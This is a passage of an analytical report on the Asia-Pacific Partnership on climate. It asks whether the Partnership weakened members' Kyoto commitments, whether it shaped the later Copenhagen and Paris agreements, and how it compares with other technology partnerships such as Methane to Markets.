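The best evidence for Dimitrov's theory would be private records from when the founders drafted the Charter, particularly if they showed officials rejecting a cheap and popular feature because it might have made the Partnership effective. Without such records, the theory is a plausible account of what some of the founders wanted, but it can't establish whether the Partnership displaced anything. The nudge in the carbon tax experiments was a sincere attempt to cut emissions, and it still reduced support for the tax. But a partnership created cynically may displace nothing if its critics remain unsatisfied.

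## Did members make weaker commitments because of the Partnership?

On the day the Partnership was announced, Giles (2005) reported in *Climate pact panned as diversionary tactic*, for *Nature*'s news service, that policy experts thought the founders had designed it to distract from Kyoto. Motives are hard to check, but most of the members made at least one public decision about emission targets between 2005 and 2012. We can compare those decisions with what we would expect if the Partnership had weakened their commitments.

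Four questions help to separate displacement from a refusal that would have happened anyway:

1. Did the government refuse before the Partnership existed? If so, the Partnership can't have caused the refusal, though it may have prolonged it.
2. Did the government cite the Partnership as a reason? A minister who does so may only be looking for cover, and one who never mentions it may still have felt its influence, so this is weaker evidence than timing.
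3. Did a new government act differently while the country stayed a member? If it accepted a binding target, membership was no bar to one. This still leaves open what the old government would have done without the Partnership.
4. Did similar countries outside the Partnership choose differently? If they refused too, a government evidently didn't need the Partnership in order to refuse.

In a clear case of displacement, a government that had been leaning towards a target would have refused one after July 2005, its ministers would have cited the Partnership when refusing, and comparable countries outside the Partnership would have accepted targets. No member meets all these conditions, but some come closer than others.

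The dates and targets below come from the United Nations treaty record and the amendment governments adopted at Doha in December 2012, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013). Targets are percentages of emissions in a base year, which is 1990 for most countries.

| Country | Partnership member? | Target for 2008–2012 | Main decision | Target for 2013–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
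| United States | Yes | 93, never ratified | Rejected Kyoto in March 2001 | None |
| Australia | Yes | 108 | Ratified on 12 December 2007 | 99.5 |
| Canada | From 2007 | 94 | Gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011 | None |
| Japan | Yes | 94 | Declined a second target on 10 December 2010 | None |
| China, India, South Korea | Yes | None | Made voluntary pledges for 2020 | None |
| European Union | No | 92 | Accepted a second target | 80 |
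| Russia | No | 100 | Declined a second target on 8 December 2010 | None |
| New Zealand | No | 100 | Chose a target under the UN convention instead | None |

### The United States

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November 1998 but never ratified it. Bush rejected the treaty more than four years before the Partnership began, so the Partnership was not the reason the United States didn't ratify.

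Yu quotes Robert Zoellick, Bush's deputy secretary of state, calling the Partnership's focus on technology a "better way" than Kyoto's requirements. Yu concludes that the US government used the Partnership to justify doing little. But the US probably wouldn't have ratified Kyoto anyway, because ratification needed 67 Senate votes and even McCain's proposed domestic cap on emissions had won only 38.

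The change of president in January 2009 is more informative, because the United States stayed in the Partnership for another 27 months. John Kerry, who attended the UN talks in Poznan in December 2008 on Barack Obama's behalf, predicted that American policy would be "as different as night from day". Falkner (2015), who quotes him, regards the election as a turning point but questions how deep the change went. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions. The Senate never voted on it because it lacked support, and Obama instead used the powers he already had under the Clean Air Act. He did not ask the Senate to ratify Kyoto or accept a target for 2013 to 2020.

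So a president who wanted binding limits couldn't get them either. The main obstacles were senators from coal and oil states and the complaint that China and India would not face binding limits. Both obstacles existed before the Partnership. The Partnership might have given American negotiators an informal place to work on a deal with those two countries.

The Partnership may still have eased the pressure on Bush from 2005 to 2008. If it did, it probably prevented only some smaller promise, since ratification was out of reach.

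### Australia

Australia's government used the Partnership against Kyoto more openly than any other government did. Anthony Albanese, then an opposition Labor politician and later prime minister, complained in *Climate Pact Spin And Hypocrisy* (2005) that selective leaks that week had promoted the Partnership as a replacement for Kyoto.

More than a year later, in November 2006, John Howard was still dismissing the treaty as symbolism and calling the Partnership a more practical way to fight climate change, according to The Daily Star's *Kyoto Protocol a symbolic failure* (2006). "The thing that matters is doing things," he said. A government statement in the official archive PM Transcripts also presents the Partnership as part of a move away from "the empty symbolism of Kyoto".

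But Howard had already refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol in June 2002, for reasons that did not depend on having an alternative to offer. The Partnership gave him a better answer to critics three years later.

Lawrence (2009), in *Australian climate policy and the Asia Pacific partnership*, argues that the Partnership was part of a strategy to show some movement on climate change while postponing serious action. But it can only have delayed Australia's ratification of Kyoto until late 2007. Howard lost the election that November, in which climate change was a key issue, and his successor, Kevin Rudd, ratified Kyoto as his first act in office. The United Nations received the ratification on 12 December 2007, 20 days before the first target period began. Even if the Partnership was the only thing that kept Howard from ratifying after July 2005, Australia still had a binding target for all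 five years from 2008 to 2012.

Spending two and a half years outside the treaty did have disadvantages for Australia. It had less say in the early talks about what should follow Kyoto's first targets, and its companies could not earn carbon credits by investing in developing countries. Anthony Albanese made the point about credits in a reply to the government in parliament, where he also described the Partnership as a "repackaging" of existing arrangements. If Howard had hoped the Partnership would settle the issue with voters, it did not do so.

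Rudd's government stayed in the Partnership after ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, so membership was evidently compatible with a binding target, although the government put in less money. Lawrence calls the decision to stay pragmatic, because Australian industry supported the Partnership and it gave the government a link to China and India, whose agreement would matter in the next treaty.

Australia's Kyoto target was easy to meet, though. Zemo Partnership's *Australia signs up to Kyoto Protocol* (2007) called the ratification "largely symbolic", because Australia was one of the few developed countries likely to meet its limit. Part of the reason, according to Loynes (2016) in *Australia and the Doha Amendment*, a guide for the Australian parliament, was a rule Australia had negotiated, the Australia Clause. It let countries in Australia's position add emissions from land clearing to their 1990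 baseline, which raised their limits. Australia's experience therefore shows that a member could take on an easy commitment, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a member could take on a demanding one.

On 9 November 2012 Australia announced that it was ready to accept a target for 2013 to 2020. Edward Davey, the British energy secretary, welcomed this as the first commitment from outside Europe (*Edward Davey comment on Australia joining Kyoto second committment period*, 2012). The Partnership had closed 19 months earlier, so the decision is not evidence of how membership affected commitments. At most, it could reflect a lasting influence on Australian policy.

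Australia's target was weak. It agreed to keep its average emissions at 99.5% of the 1990 level, while the European Union agreed to 80%. The Climate Change Authority, which advises the Australian government on its targets, recommended an emissions budget for the same eight years that would have been equivalent to 90.3% (*Appendix B Global action to reduce greenhouse gas emissions*). Australia emitted 4,316 million tonnes over the period against an allowed 4,512 million, or about 4% below the limit, according to final UN accounts (UNFCCC, 2024).

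This is consistent with a lasting loss of ambition, but Australia had also bargained hard for a lenient target in 1997, eight years before the Partnership. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD 2012), the conditions Australia attached in 2012 concerned progress towards a new global agreement in 2015, a commitment period ending in 2020, and access to the carbon markets. None of them had much to do with technology partnerships.

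### Canada

For Canada, the timing is weaker evidence that the Partnership had no effect. Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002 under a Liberal government. The Conservatives took office early in 2006, about six months after the Partnership's launch, and soon said they could not meet the Kyoto target. Canada had not yet joined the Partnership, but joining was already an option.

Canada's government also cited the Partnership from the start. In April 2006 the environment minister, Rona Ambrose, said that she had been looking at it "for a number of months" because its principles were "very much in line with where our government wants to go". ENN's *Canada Backs Breakaway Six-Nation Climate Group* reported her remarks alongside the government's statement about missing the target. A Canadian minister said more bluntly in a speech that year, published in Pick-upau's *Speaking notes for minister*,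 that "Kyoto is not the only game in town". In a debate on 4 May 2006, which openparliament.ca reproduces, a member of parliament urged the government not to treat the Partnership and Kyoto as an "either-or situation".

The main reason to doubt that the Partnership changed the outcome is how far Canada was from its Kyoto target. On 11 May 2006 Ambrose told the House of Commons that emissions were 35% above the target, which she blamed on the Liberals. The target was 94% of 1990 emissions, so Canada was emitting about 127% of its 1990 level. To comply through domestic reductions alone, it would have had to cut emissions by about a quarter and hold them there on average from 2008, less than two years away.

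Kyoto allowed a country in this position to buy allowances from others. But in the same statement, the Government of Canada (2006) promised to spend money for the environment in Canada. A government unwilling to buy allowances or cut emissions by a quarter could not comply, whatever other forums it could join.

Canada also had other excuses. The speech that named the Partnership also mentioned the UN convention and the G8's climate dialogue with large developing countries as places where Canada could work on the problem, so the minister would still have had alternatives to cite without the Partnership. Ambrose wasn't in a hurry to join, either. She told reporters that Canada had to "clean up our own backyard" first, according to Agence France-Presse's *Canada To Adopt US Climate Change Policies*, and Canada became a member only in October 2007, about 18 months later.

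The same party governed Canada throughout its membership, so there is no later government to compare. The important change came before Canada joined, when a government that had supported Kyoto without cutting emissions lost an election to a party openly sceptical of the treaty.

Peter Kent, a later environment minister, announced Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto on 12 December 2011, eight months after the Partnership had closed. He said the withdrawal "formalizes what we have said since 2006", and objected that the treaty did not commit the United States or China to any reductions. IISD (2011) reports that Kent named the Durban Platform as the way forward. This agreement, then only days old, was to negotiate a new UN accord that would apply to every country. The UN received Canada's notice three days after the announcement, and the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, just over two weeks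 before the first target period ended.

Canada's ministers used the Partnership to make their position sound respectable. It may have made giving up on the target politically easier, but they would probably have given up on it anyway.

### Japan

Japan kept its first Kyoto target and remained in the treaty, but it refused to take on a target for 2013 to 2020. Its refusal is dated 10 December 2010, more than five years after it joined the Partnership, so the timing does not rule out that the Partnership displaced this commitment.

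Japan also drew on the Partnership's ideas in the negotiations. Yu cites McGee and Taplin, who found that Japan used them at Bali in 2007 to argue for targets by industry, measured by emissions intensity, as an alternative to binding national limits. This is the kind of direct evidence we would expect if displacement had occurred. In submissions to the UN the following year, however, Japan described the Partnership as a source of data for its sectoral approach, which would still have produced a numerical limit for each country. At least in those submissions, Japan was using the Partnership to argue for a different way of setting national limits.

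Companies pushed for a weaker goal for 2020. On 17 March 2009 the business federation Keidanren and its member associations took out full-page newspaper advertisements about Japan's goal. The government was considering six options, from a 25% cut in emissions to a 4% increase. Keidanren wanted the increase, again pointing to how efficient Japanese factories already were.

The government changed that September, while Japan was still a member. Yukio Hatoyama, the new prime minister, promised to cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by 2020 if the other major economies also agreed to ambitious goals. Keidanren had chosen the opposite end of the range. But fifteen months later, with Hatoyama's party still in power, Japan told the UN that it did not intend to accept a second Kyoto target.

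The new government was willing to promise much more than the old one, but not in a treaty that set no emissions limits for Japan's main competitors. In a 2007 submission to the UN, Japan had asked for "meaningful participation" by all major emitters, and METI, the industry ministry, had called for the same thing in 2004, before the Partnership existed. A second round of Kyoto targets would not have met that demand.

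The Partnership may still have strengthened Japanese resistance. For five years it gave METI and the steelmakers a working example of climate cooperation without national limits, which a government under pressure from industry could have found useful when it made its choice. I am less confident in ruling out displacement for Japan than for any other member, because Japan had a real choice, made it while it was a member, and had already used the Partnership's ideas in the talks.

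### China, India and South Korea

These three countries joined Kyoto in 2002 without emission targets, so they had none to abandon. The Partnership could have weakened their commitments only by making them less willing to accept new ones. *The Group of 77 in the International Climate Negotiations* (Kasa, Gullberg and Heggelund, 2008) describes the Partnership as an alternative climate strategy for a coalition of rich and developing countries, which appeared when the UN talks had been close to deadlock since the American exit in 2001.

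In the event, all three promised more than they had before. In January 2010, after the Copenhagen summit, they sent the UN voluntary goals for 2020:

- China would cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output to 40–45% below the 2005 level.
- India would cut its emissions intensity to 20–25% below the 2005 level, leaving out agriculture.
- South Korea would keep its emissions 30% below the level it expected without new policies.

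None of these goals was binding. If China's economy grew 8% a year from 2005 to 2020, output would reach about 3.2 times its 2005 level, and the country's emissions could rise by 75–90% without breaking its goal.

Large developing countries outside the Partnership, such as Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, also made voluntary pledges, and none accepted a binding Kyoto target. Mexico is a useful comparison for South Korea because both belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and neither had a binding Kyoto target. Belonging to the Partnership made no visible difference to the kind of pledge these countries were willing to make.

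For China, the Partnership looks more like an addition to the UN talks than a rival to them. Its projects were compatible with those that earned credits under Kyoto. Chinese leaders preferred it to UN commitments, but there is little sign that they would have accepted a commitment without it, or that they put less effort into the UN talks because of it. China and India later agreed to report regularly on their emissions and pledges, according to the Climate Change Authority, and China opened its first five pilot emissions trading schemes in 2013. By the Paris talks in 2015, China had announced that its emissions would peak by 2030, and adelphi's *Bonn climate negotiations* describes a shift from intensity targets to absolute ones.

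South Korea's case is less certain because it was rich enough for other countries to expect more of it. According to press coverage of the Partnership's launch, the Korean Federation for Environmental Movement urged the government to leave, saying that the United States and Australia had proposed the pact to deflect criticism. South Korea nevertheless later planned an emissions trading scheme for 2015, a much stricter measure than anything in the Partnership's Charter.

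Yu concedes that no direct evidence links membership to any change in the developing members' behavior. This also leaves little basis for crediting the Partnership with their pledges.

### Russia and New Zealand

In a message dated 8 December 2010, two days before Japan's, Russia told the UN that it did not intend to take a second target. Russia had never belonged to the Partnership. Its emissions had fallen steeply when Soviet industry collapsed, so it could have met another target near the 1990 level without much trouble.

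New Zealand opted out of Kyoto's second commitment period on the day Australia said it would join, as Seed Daily's *Australia to sign up for Kyoto 2* reports. New Zealand stayed in the treaty but took its 2020 target under the UN convention, where it would not be legally binding. In late 2015 it formally accepted the Doha amendment, which contained no target for it, according to IISD (2015).

These two refusals show that a government could turn down a second target without the Partnership's influence. But neither country is a close match for Japan. New Zealand is small and has a large farming sector, while Russia exports oil and gas.

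Of the Partnership's four industrialised members, only Australia took a Kyoto target for 2013 to 2020. Among industrialised non-members, the European Union and eight other countries took targets, and only Russia and New Zealand dropped out. This difference fits the critics' view, but one would expect it even if the Partnership had no effect on its members. The Partnership attracted governments that already disliked Kyoto, and the United States had rejected Kyoto before the Partnership existed.

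Geography explains the pattern better. The European Union had already written a 20% cut by 2020 into its own law, so the Kyoto target added little to what its members had to do. Most of the others that accepted were its neighbours, and some had close ties to its climate policy. Norway, for example, takes part in the European emissions trading system. Among the rich countries outside Europe, Australia accepted and the United States, Canada, Japan and New Zealand did not. Of these five, only New Zealand had never joined the Partnership. Five countries are far too few to show that membership helped, but they don't support the idea that it was the deciding factor.

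### Could the targets have been deeper?

The Partnership could also have left some targets weaker than they would otherwise have been. The Doha decision asked countries with second-period targets to consider raising them, in line with a total cut by industrialised countries of at least 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. The Climate Change Authority cites an estimate that these countries' pledges added up to a cut of only 12–18%.

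The Partnership's members contributed to this gap, but so did others. The European Union, which had criticised the Partnership since its launch, promised a 20% cut. It would go to 30% only if other developed countries made comparable commitments and developing countries contributed adequately. Australia and Switzerland attached similar conditions to their higher offers.

These conditions complicate the comparison with non-members. If the Partnership had made Japan or Canada offer less than it otherwise would have, the European Union could have stayed at 20% because its condition for going further was not met. Comparing members with non-members would then miss the part of the damage that fell outside the Partnership. There is no evidence that this happened, and American and Chinese reluctance was probably enough to keep the European Union at 20%, but the comparison can't rule it out.

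Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this history. Kellow (2010), in *Is the Asia-Pacific Partnership a viable alternative to Kyoto?*, argues that Kyoto failed on its own, because important countries stayed out and many of those that joined did not deliver. Taplin and McGee (2010) call the Partnership a contributor to "the crumbling of climate governance". Kellow's account fits the American refusal and Canada's missed target well, since both problems began before the Partnership. But the Partnership could still have done harm, because a treaty already in trouble may be easier to damage, and ministers in Australia and Canada plainly used the Partnership to argue against Kyoto.

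Yu takes a position between the two, arguing that the Partnership was at first a bad influence on governments because it gave them an excuse to do little. But the United States and Australia failed to persuade others that governments could leave climate change to companies and technology, so the lasting harm that critics feared did not occur.

Nobody can observe what Howard, Ambrose or the Japanese cabinet would have done without the Partnership, and their public statements are a poor guide because politicians choose the reasons that sound best. Private records would be more useful, particularly Canadian ones from early 2006 and Japanese ones from late 2010. The case for displacement would be much stronger if these records showed that ministers had been prepared to accept a target but changed their minds because the Partnership offered a way to avoid it.

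## Did the Partnership change what later climate talks were about?

The Partnership could have changed a government's idea of what a climate agreement should contain without changing that government's own target. In 1997, governments negotiated binding limits for rich countries and none for poor ones. At Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015, they agreed that countries would announce goals of their own choosing, which nobody could force them to meet. The Partnership, which came between the 1997 and 2009 talks, also had no binding limits and asked the same of its rich and poor members, so some of its critics think it helped bring about the change.

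### The argument about ideas

McGee and Taplin made the fullest version of this case in 2009. They argue that the United States, Australia, Japan and Canada used the Partnership to promote a view they call "deregulatory ecological modernisation". On this view, companies do most of the work of spreading clean technology, mainly through trade, and governments spend a little public money on information that the market fails to supply. This excludes binding targets, and therefore a global carbon market, since companies buy permits only if someone limits their emissions. McGee and Taplin think the four countries were resisting deeper targets for rich countries after 2012.

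In 2014 McGee and Taplin returned to the founders' claim that the Partnership would complement the UN process. They concluded that the two rested on conflicting principles, because the UN treaties expect governments to intervene and rich countries to do more than poor ones. A country can legally belong to both arrangements, but its officials will discuss different questions in each. If a steelworks in India was inefficient, a negotiator under the UN convention might ask how much Japan should contribute to improving it, while in the Partnership the question was whether its owners wanted to buy Japanese equipment.

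McGee and Taplin reached these conclusions by close reading. They used the political theorist John Dryzek's concept of a "discourse", a shared set of ideas and assumptions that people use to make sense of a situation. They compared the assumptions behind the Partnership with those behind the UN treaties. Their evidence includes a count of the Partnership's projects, most of which supplied information to companies.

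This is a good way to find out whether two institutions rest on different ideas, but not whether one of them influenced anybody. McGee (2011) acknowledges this limit in *Exclusive Minilateralism*, where he distinguishes scholars who test whether ideas caused a government to act from those, like himself, who study how powerful countries shape the ideas that everyone else takes for granted. Dryzek also accepts that ideas alone cannot explain international politics.

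If a phrase from the Partnership's documents turns up in a later agreement, the negotiators may have taken it from the Partnership. But the same American officials may have worked on both texts, or both may have drawn on something older, such as the US Senate's 1997 demand for commitments from developing countries. Better evidence of influence would be a government outside the Partnership rejecting one of its ideas before 2005 and accepting it afterwards, with some record of why.

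### The Sydney Declaration

In September 2007 Australia hosted the leaders of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies that included every member of the Partnership except India. Greenpeace, which had seen a leaked draft of the climate declaration, accused Howard and Bush in its *APEC declaration briefing* (2007) of trying to derail talks on extending Kyoto to protect coal and other fossil fuels. Howard (2007) called the final declaration "a new international consensus for the region and for the world" in *APEC Leaders' Sydney Declaration on Climate Change, Energy Security and Clean Development*.

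The main target in the declaration APEC (2007) adopted in Sydney was an "aspirational goal" of reducing energy intensity, the energy an economy uses per unit of output, by at least 25% between 2005 and 2030. The goal applied to the region as a whole, so no country could miss it individually. Howard had also wanted a long-term goal for global emissions, but according to McGee, China was reluctant to discuss one. The leaders agreed only to work towards a "common understanding" of what such a goal might be.

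A 25% cut in energy intensity over 25 years is about 1.1% a year. If the region's economies grew by 3% a year, they could meet the goal and still use 57% more energy in 2030 than in 2005. China was already planning much faster cuts at home. Hu (2008), in *Remarks at the Major Economies Meeting On Energy Security and Climate Change*, restated its target of cutting energy intensity by 20% in the five years to 2010, which is over 4% a year. Campaigners also pointed out that Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, had dismissed aspirational targets as a "political stunt" that April.

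The intensity goal and the emphasis on coal technology resemble the Partnership. But the leaders also affirmed the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, called the UN process "the appropriate multilateral forum" for climate negotiations, and asked for a post-2012 agreement that would reduce global emissions. They mentioned the Partnership once, in a list with programmes on methane, hydrogen and other technologies. If Howard and Bush hoped to replace the UN talks, the other leaders did not agree to that.

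### The Major Economies Meeting

Bush had announced a larger forum of his own in May 2007. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2007), the Major Economies Meeting would bring together 17 economies, including the European Union, Brazil and South Africa, to agree on a long-term global goal. Each country would also set "midterm national targets" to suit its own energy supply and needs. These targets are much closer to the pledges of Copenhagen and Paris than anything in the Partnership's Charter.

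McGee quotes the Bush administration's intention that the new forum "build on" the Partnership, and the forum's meetings borrowed the Partnership's practice of gathering people from particular industries to plan joint work. APEC's leaders had welcomed the forum in Sydney, and the White House quoted their welcome when the first meeting opened in Washington on 27 September. The three initiatives supported one another, as one would expect when the same two governments were behind much of the work.

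The other participants were polite but conceded little. According to the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Chairman's Summary* (2007), they all stressed the central role of the UN convention. They also understood that any long-term goal would be aspirational and that nobody should use it "as a basis for burden sharing". So even if they agreed on a global total, no country could be asked to accept a particular share of it. In *Statement by David Doniger*, Doniger, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, called Bush's policy an "ineffective, voluntary, bake-sale approach" because it still ruled out any mandatory limit on American emissions.

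The forum's leaders met in Japan in July 2008. Under the Major Economies Meeting's *Declaration of Leaders Meeting of Major Economies* (2008), developed countries would adopt economy-wide goals to achieve "absolute emission reductions". Developing countries would aim only to keep emissions below the level expected without new policies. The forum Bush had created therefore still gave rich and poor countries different duties.

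McGee reads the declaration less generously, noting that it let developed countries, "where applicable", concentrate on stopping the growth of their emissions. This suited Bush, who expected American emissions to keep growing until 2025. It was a concession to the United States, but the leaders wrote that such countries would "first" stop the growth, which makes it a step towards absolute cuts and not a substitute for them. Bush's 2002 goal had concerned only emissions intensity, so on paper the United States had moved towards the UN position too. At the same meeting, Hu described the UN convention and Kyoto as the "main channel" for negotiations, and other initiatives as "useful supplements".

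Obama kept the forum in 2009 and renamed it the Major Economies Forum. His White House gave it two subjects, clean technology and the need for a broad international agreement. At L'Aquila in Italy that July, the leaders of the Major Economies Forum (2009) recognised the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2°C. They said developed countries would take the lead with "robust aggregate and individual reductions" in emissions. They also aimed to double public investment in clean technology research by 2015.

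Agence Europe's *EU speaks of beneficial but insufficient breakthrough by Major Economies Forum* (2009) reports that the forum's members did not adopt the G8's goal of halving the world's emissions by 2050. Still, by then they were discussing emission cuts in a way that the Partnership's founders had avoided. The small group had continued after Bush left office, but his case against targets had lost influence. McGee and Taplin concluded in 2009 that the Partnership's way of thinking seemed to be losing ground after the changes of government in Washington and Canberra.

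### Industry targets at Bali

The Partnership's influence is clearest in the sectoral approach Japan proposed at the UN conference in Bali in December 2007, with emissions intensity targets for each industry in both rich and poor countries.

Suppose steelmakers everywhere had to reduce their emissions from 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel to 1.8. Japanese mills would then face the same standard as their Chinese competitors, which Japanese manufacturers had wanted for years. But if the world made 20% more steel, total emissions would rise by 8%. Countries with old, inefficient mills would also have to make the largest cuts, and many of those countries are poor, so the standard would be close to the reverse of the UN principle unless rich countries paid for the new equipment.

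Governments included sectoral approaches in the Bali Action Plan, the agenda for the next two years of talks. They also set up two tracks of negotiations, one on further binding targets for the rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol and one that included all countries, among them the United States. Japan had therefore got its idea onto the agenda, but not in place of binding targets. In 2008 the leaders of the Major Economies Meeting promised only to "consider" sectoral approaches, and only in a form "consistent with the Convention".

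Yu notes that the G8, the OECD and the International Energy Agency had all paid more attention to sectoral approaches since 2005, but does not think the Partnership was solely responsible. Sectoral approaches did not prevail, and countries instead made national pledges after Copenhagen and again for Paris.

### Building block or Trojan horse?

Kellow takes a much more favorable view of these forums. He thinks Kyoto had already failed, and that the large UN meetings are slow and produce weak agreements because so many countries have to consent. In a small group, the main emitters can learn one another's positions. He calls the Partnership an important building block for the Major Economies Meeting and Obama's later forum. If he is right, the Partnership may have helped the UN talks by giving American, Chinese and Indian officials a calmer place to meet.

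The political scientist Robyn Eckersley, whose objections McGee summarises, doubts that smaller meetings solve the problem. The hardest disagreements in the UN talks are between large emitters, which bring those disagreements to the smaller meetings. Smaller meetings also leave out low-lying island states, which have the most to lose. Other countries may also refuse to accept a deal they had no part in making.

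The forums' record supports Eckersley on the first point. China resisted a global emissions goal among 21 APEC economies, much as it did in the UN, and the 17 members of Obama's forum could not agree on a collective figure for medium-term cuts. There is some evidence for Kellow too, since the leaders at L'Aquila accepted language on 2°C that Bush's meetings had not produced. But the United States had a new president by then, so it is hard to give much of the credit to the size of the group.

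Vihma (2009), in *Friendly neighbor or Trojan Horse?*, asked how voluntary initiatives like the Partnership interact with the UN climate treaties. A friendly neighbour would help the UN talks from outside, for instance by settling an argument between two large emitters. A Trojan horse would undermine the talks while its members claimed to be helping. The members' endorsements of the UN process don't show which kind the Partnership was, because the founders of either kind would have endorsed it.

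Yu thinks the Partnership failed to discredit government commitments but did spread its working methods. Small groups of countries, close work with companies, and cooperation between rich and poor members on equal terms all became more common. The Clean Energy Ministerial, set up under Obama, used all three.

Yu's finding about government commitments is more convincing than the one about methods. Governments kept negotiating emission goals after 2005, but the methods were already spreading before the Partnership began. The UN's 2002 development summit in Johannesburg had promoted partnerships with companies, as Yu acknowledges. Bush and Howard were also not the only leaders enthusiastic about small groups, since the Canadian prime minister Paul Martin had proposed a climate change forum for the leaders of twenty important countries.

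### Copenhagen and Paris

McGee thinks these small forums influenced how governments negotiated at Copenhagen. Denmark, the host, prepared a text in private talks with 20 to 30 countries. *The Guardian* published a leaked copy on the second day, and the developing countries' negotiating group denounced it as undemocratic. Near the end of the conference, 26 leaders worked through the night on another text but failed to reach agreement. The next day the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa met privately and agreed on a three-page text that became the Copenhagen Accord. Five countries then rejected it in the full meeting, which needed consensus, so the conference only "noted" it. Governments formally adopted its main elements a year later in Cancún.

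This was small-group diplomacy, but the Partnership is an unlikely source for it. Brazil and South Africa were at the meeting but had never belonged to the Partnership, and Partnership members Japan, Australia, South Korea and Canada were absent. Obama's forum is a more plausible influence, because all five countries at the meeting belonged to it and it had met five times before the conference. The leaders also had an obvious reason to try a smaller meeting, because the larger one had just failed.

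McGee also thinks the Partnership lowered ambition. The modelling done for the Partnership and the pledges made after Copenhagen both implied warming of more than 3°C, which he takes as a sign that the main emitters had lowered expectations of what the world could achieve. They may have, but each government pledged only what it was prepared to offer, and reluctant governments would have produced a weak total even without the Partnership.

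The form of the pledges has a simpler explanation that does not involve the Partnership. The US Senate objected to limits for rich countries alone, as in Kyoto, and China and India would not accept binding limits while they were still much poorer than the West. Negotiators who wanted all three countries in one agreement could still ask every country for a promise that it had no legal duty to keep.

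Most of the features of Copenhagen and Paris also have origins outside the Partnership:

| Feature of the later agreements | Did the Partnership have it? | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Emission goals that are not binding | It set no emission goals | The UN convention's aim for 2000 |
| Action by developing countries too | Yes | The US Senate's demand in 1997 |
| Money from rich countries for poor ones | No such duty | The UN convention |
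| A limit on warming | No | European Union policy since 1996 |

Senate politics influenced the Paris Agreement. Every country must submit a pledge and update it every five years, but none is legally obliged to achieve its pledge. The final draft stated that developed countries "shall" take the lead with emission cuts across their whole economies. American negotiators insisted on changing this to "should" before they would accept the text, because a new legal duty to cut emissions would probably have needed the Senate's approval. Obama then joined the agreement without a Senate vote.

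There is a stronger case that the Partnership influenced how the Paris Agreement treats developing countries. They must submit pledges just as rich countries do, which is a large change from Kyoto. Yu suggests, without direct evidence, that the Partnership may have made China more comfortable in forums that put less emphasis on the difference between rich and poor countries. Yu cites China's joint climate announcement with the United States in November 2014 as the clearest sign of this new attitude. But in that announcement the two governments still affirmed differentiated responsibilities, "in light of different national circumstances", and the same words appear in the Paris Agreement. By 2014 China was also emitting roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as the United States, so other governments had good reason to expect more of it than they had in 1997.

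## Did other climate technology partnerships follow the same pattern?

The Asia-Pacific Partnership was one of several technology partnerships that the United States helped found between 2001 and 2015. It had little money, measured no emission cuts and closed soon after its main founders left office. The others differed in purpose and budget, and the later ones began under a president who wanted a new UN climate agreement. Comparing them shows which of the Partnership's problems came from its being a voluntary technology agreement rather than from its founders' opposition to the Kyoto Protocol.

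### Nuclear power, carbon storage and hydrogen

Nine countries, including the United States, France and Japan, set up the Generation IV International Forum in 2001 to develop new types of nuclear reactor. The next year they chose six designs to work on, and each member pays for the research it wants to do. The forum has run for more than twenty years. It would be unfair to judge it by the emissions it has saved, because it mostly produces designs and safety studies, and a new kind of reactor takes decades to reach the grid.

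The Bush administration launched the Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum in 2003. In 2006 Connaughton told the Senate that its members were 21 countries and the European Commission, and that it had recognised ten projects, four with American participation. Recognition was an endorsement and brought no money. De Coninck and colleagues point out that some clean coal technologies need experience with working plants more than further basic research. A forum can spread the lessons from such plants, but others have to pay to build them.

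A hydrogen partnership also founded in 2003, now called IPHE, coordinates research and safety standards for hydrogen fuel. It was still sending its members updates in 2026, including items from the US Energy Department.

None of the three asked members for a fixed sum of money or a cut in emissions. They fitted Bush's argument that technology was a better approach than Kyoto, but each covered a narrow field. A hydrogen research network, for example, would have been an odd substitute for a national emissions limit. The partnerships also cost little to maintain, which probably helps explain why they lasted.

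### Methane to Markets

Methane leaks from coal mines, landfills, gas pipelines and manure. It is the main ingredient of natural gas, so owners who capture it can burn or sell it, and a meter can record how much they capture. Voluntary cooperation is therefore more likely to work for methane than for carbon capture.

Fourteen countries founded the Methane to Markets Partnership in 2004 to develop a "pipeline of projects", according to the Global Methane Initiative's *History and Impact of GMI*. The United States planned to spend up to $53 million on it over five years. Engineers would estimate how much gas a site released and whether capturing it would be profitable, and the owner would decide whether to invest. The programme has produced 1,648 measurement and feasibility studies but only 23 demonstration projects. Doing far more studies than demonstrations makes sense when the equipment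 already exists and owners mainly lack information about their sites.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept a database of the projects. The table combines EPA's *2021 Accomplishments in Methane Mitigation, Recovery, and Use through U.S.-Supported International Efforts* (2023) with its reports for 2022 and 2023, both published in 2024. The latest total comes from the Global Methane Initiative's *Overview of Accomplishments*. All figures are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

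| Year | Cut that year | Total since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39 | 538 |
| 2022 | 40 | 643 |
| 2023 | 31 | 670 |
| 2024 | About 19, by subtraction | 689 |

The total rose by 105 million tonnes in 2022, from 538 million to 643 million, although the projects cut only 40 million that year. A change in the conversion from methane to carbon dioxide would explain the difference. If EPA had been counting each tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide and then switched to 28, the old total would become 603 million, and adding 40 million gives 643 million.

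The yearly cuts seem to have shrunk since then. The 2024 figure is rough because later corrections to the database can change the totals. For 2023, the same subtraction gives 27, but EPA reported more than 31.

No other partnership discussed here has a record of emissions savings comparable to the Global Methane Initiative's, but that record has weaknesses. The initiative calls its estimates conservative, yet they combine actual cuts from projects it supported with potential cuts from projects it only identified. The estimates also don't show what project owners would have done without help. Some would have captured the methane anyway because it was worth money. Others could sell credits under the Kyoto Protocol, so the binding treaty may have paid for some of the cuts that the voluntary partnership counts.

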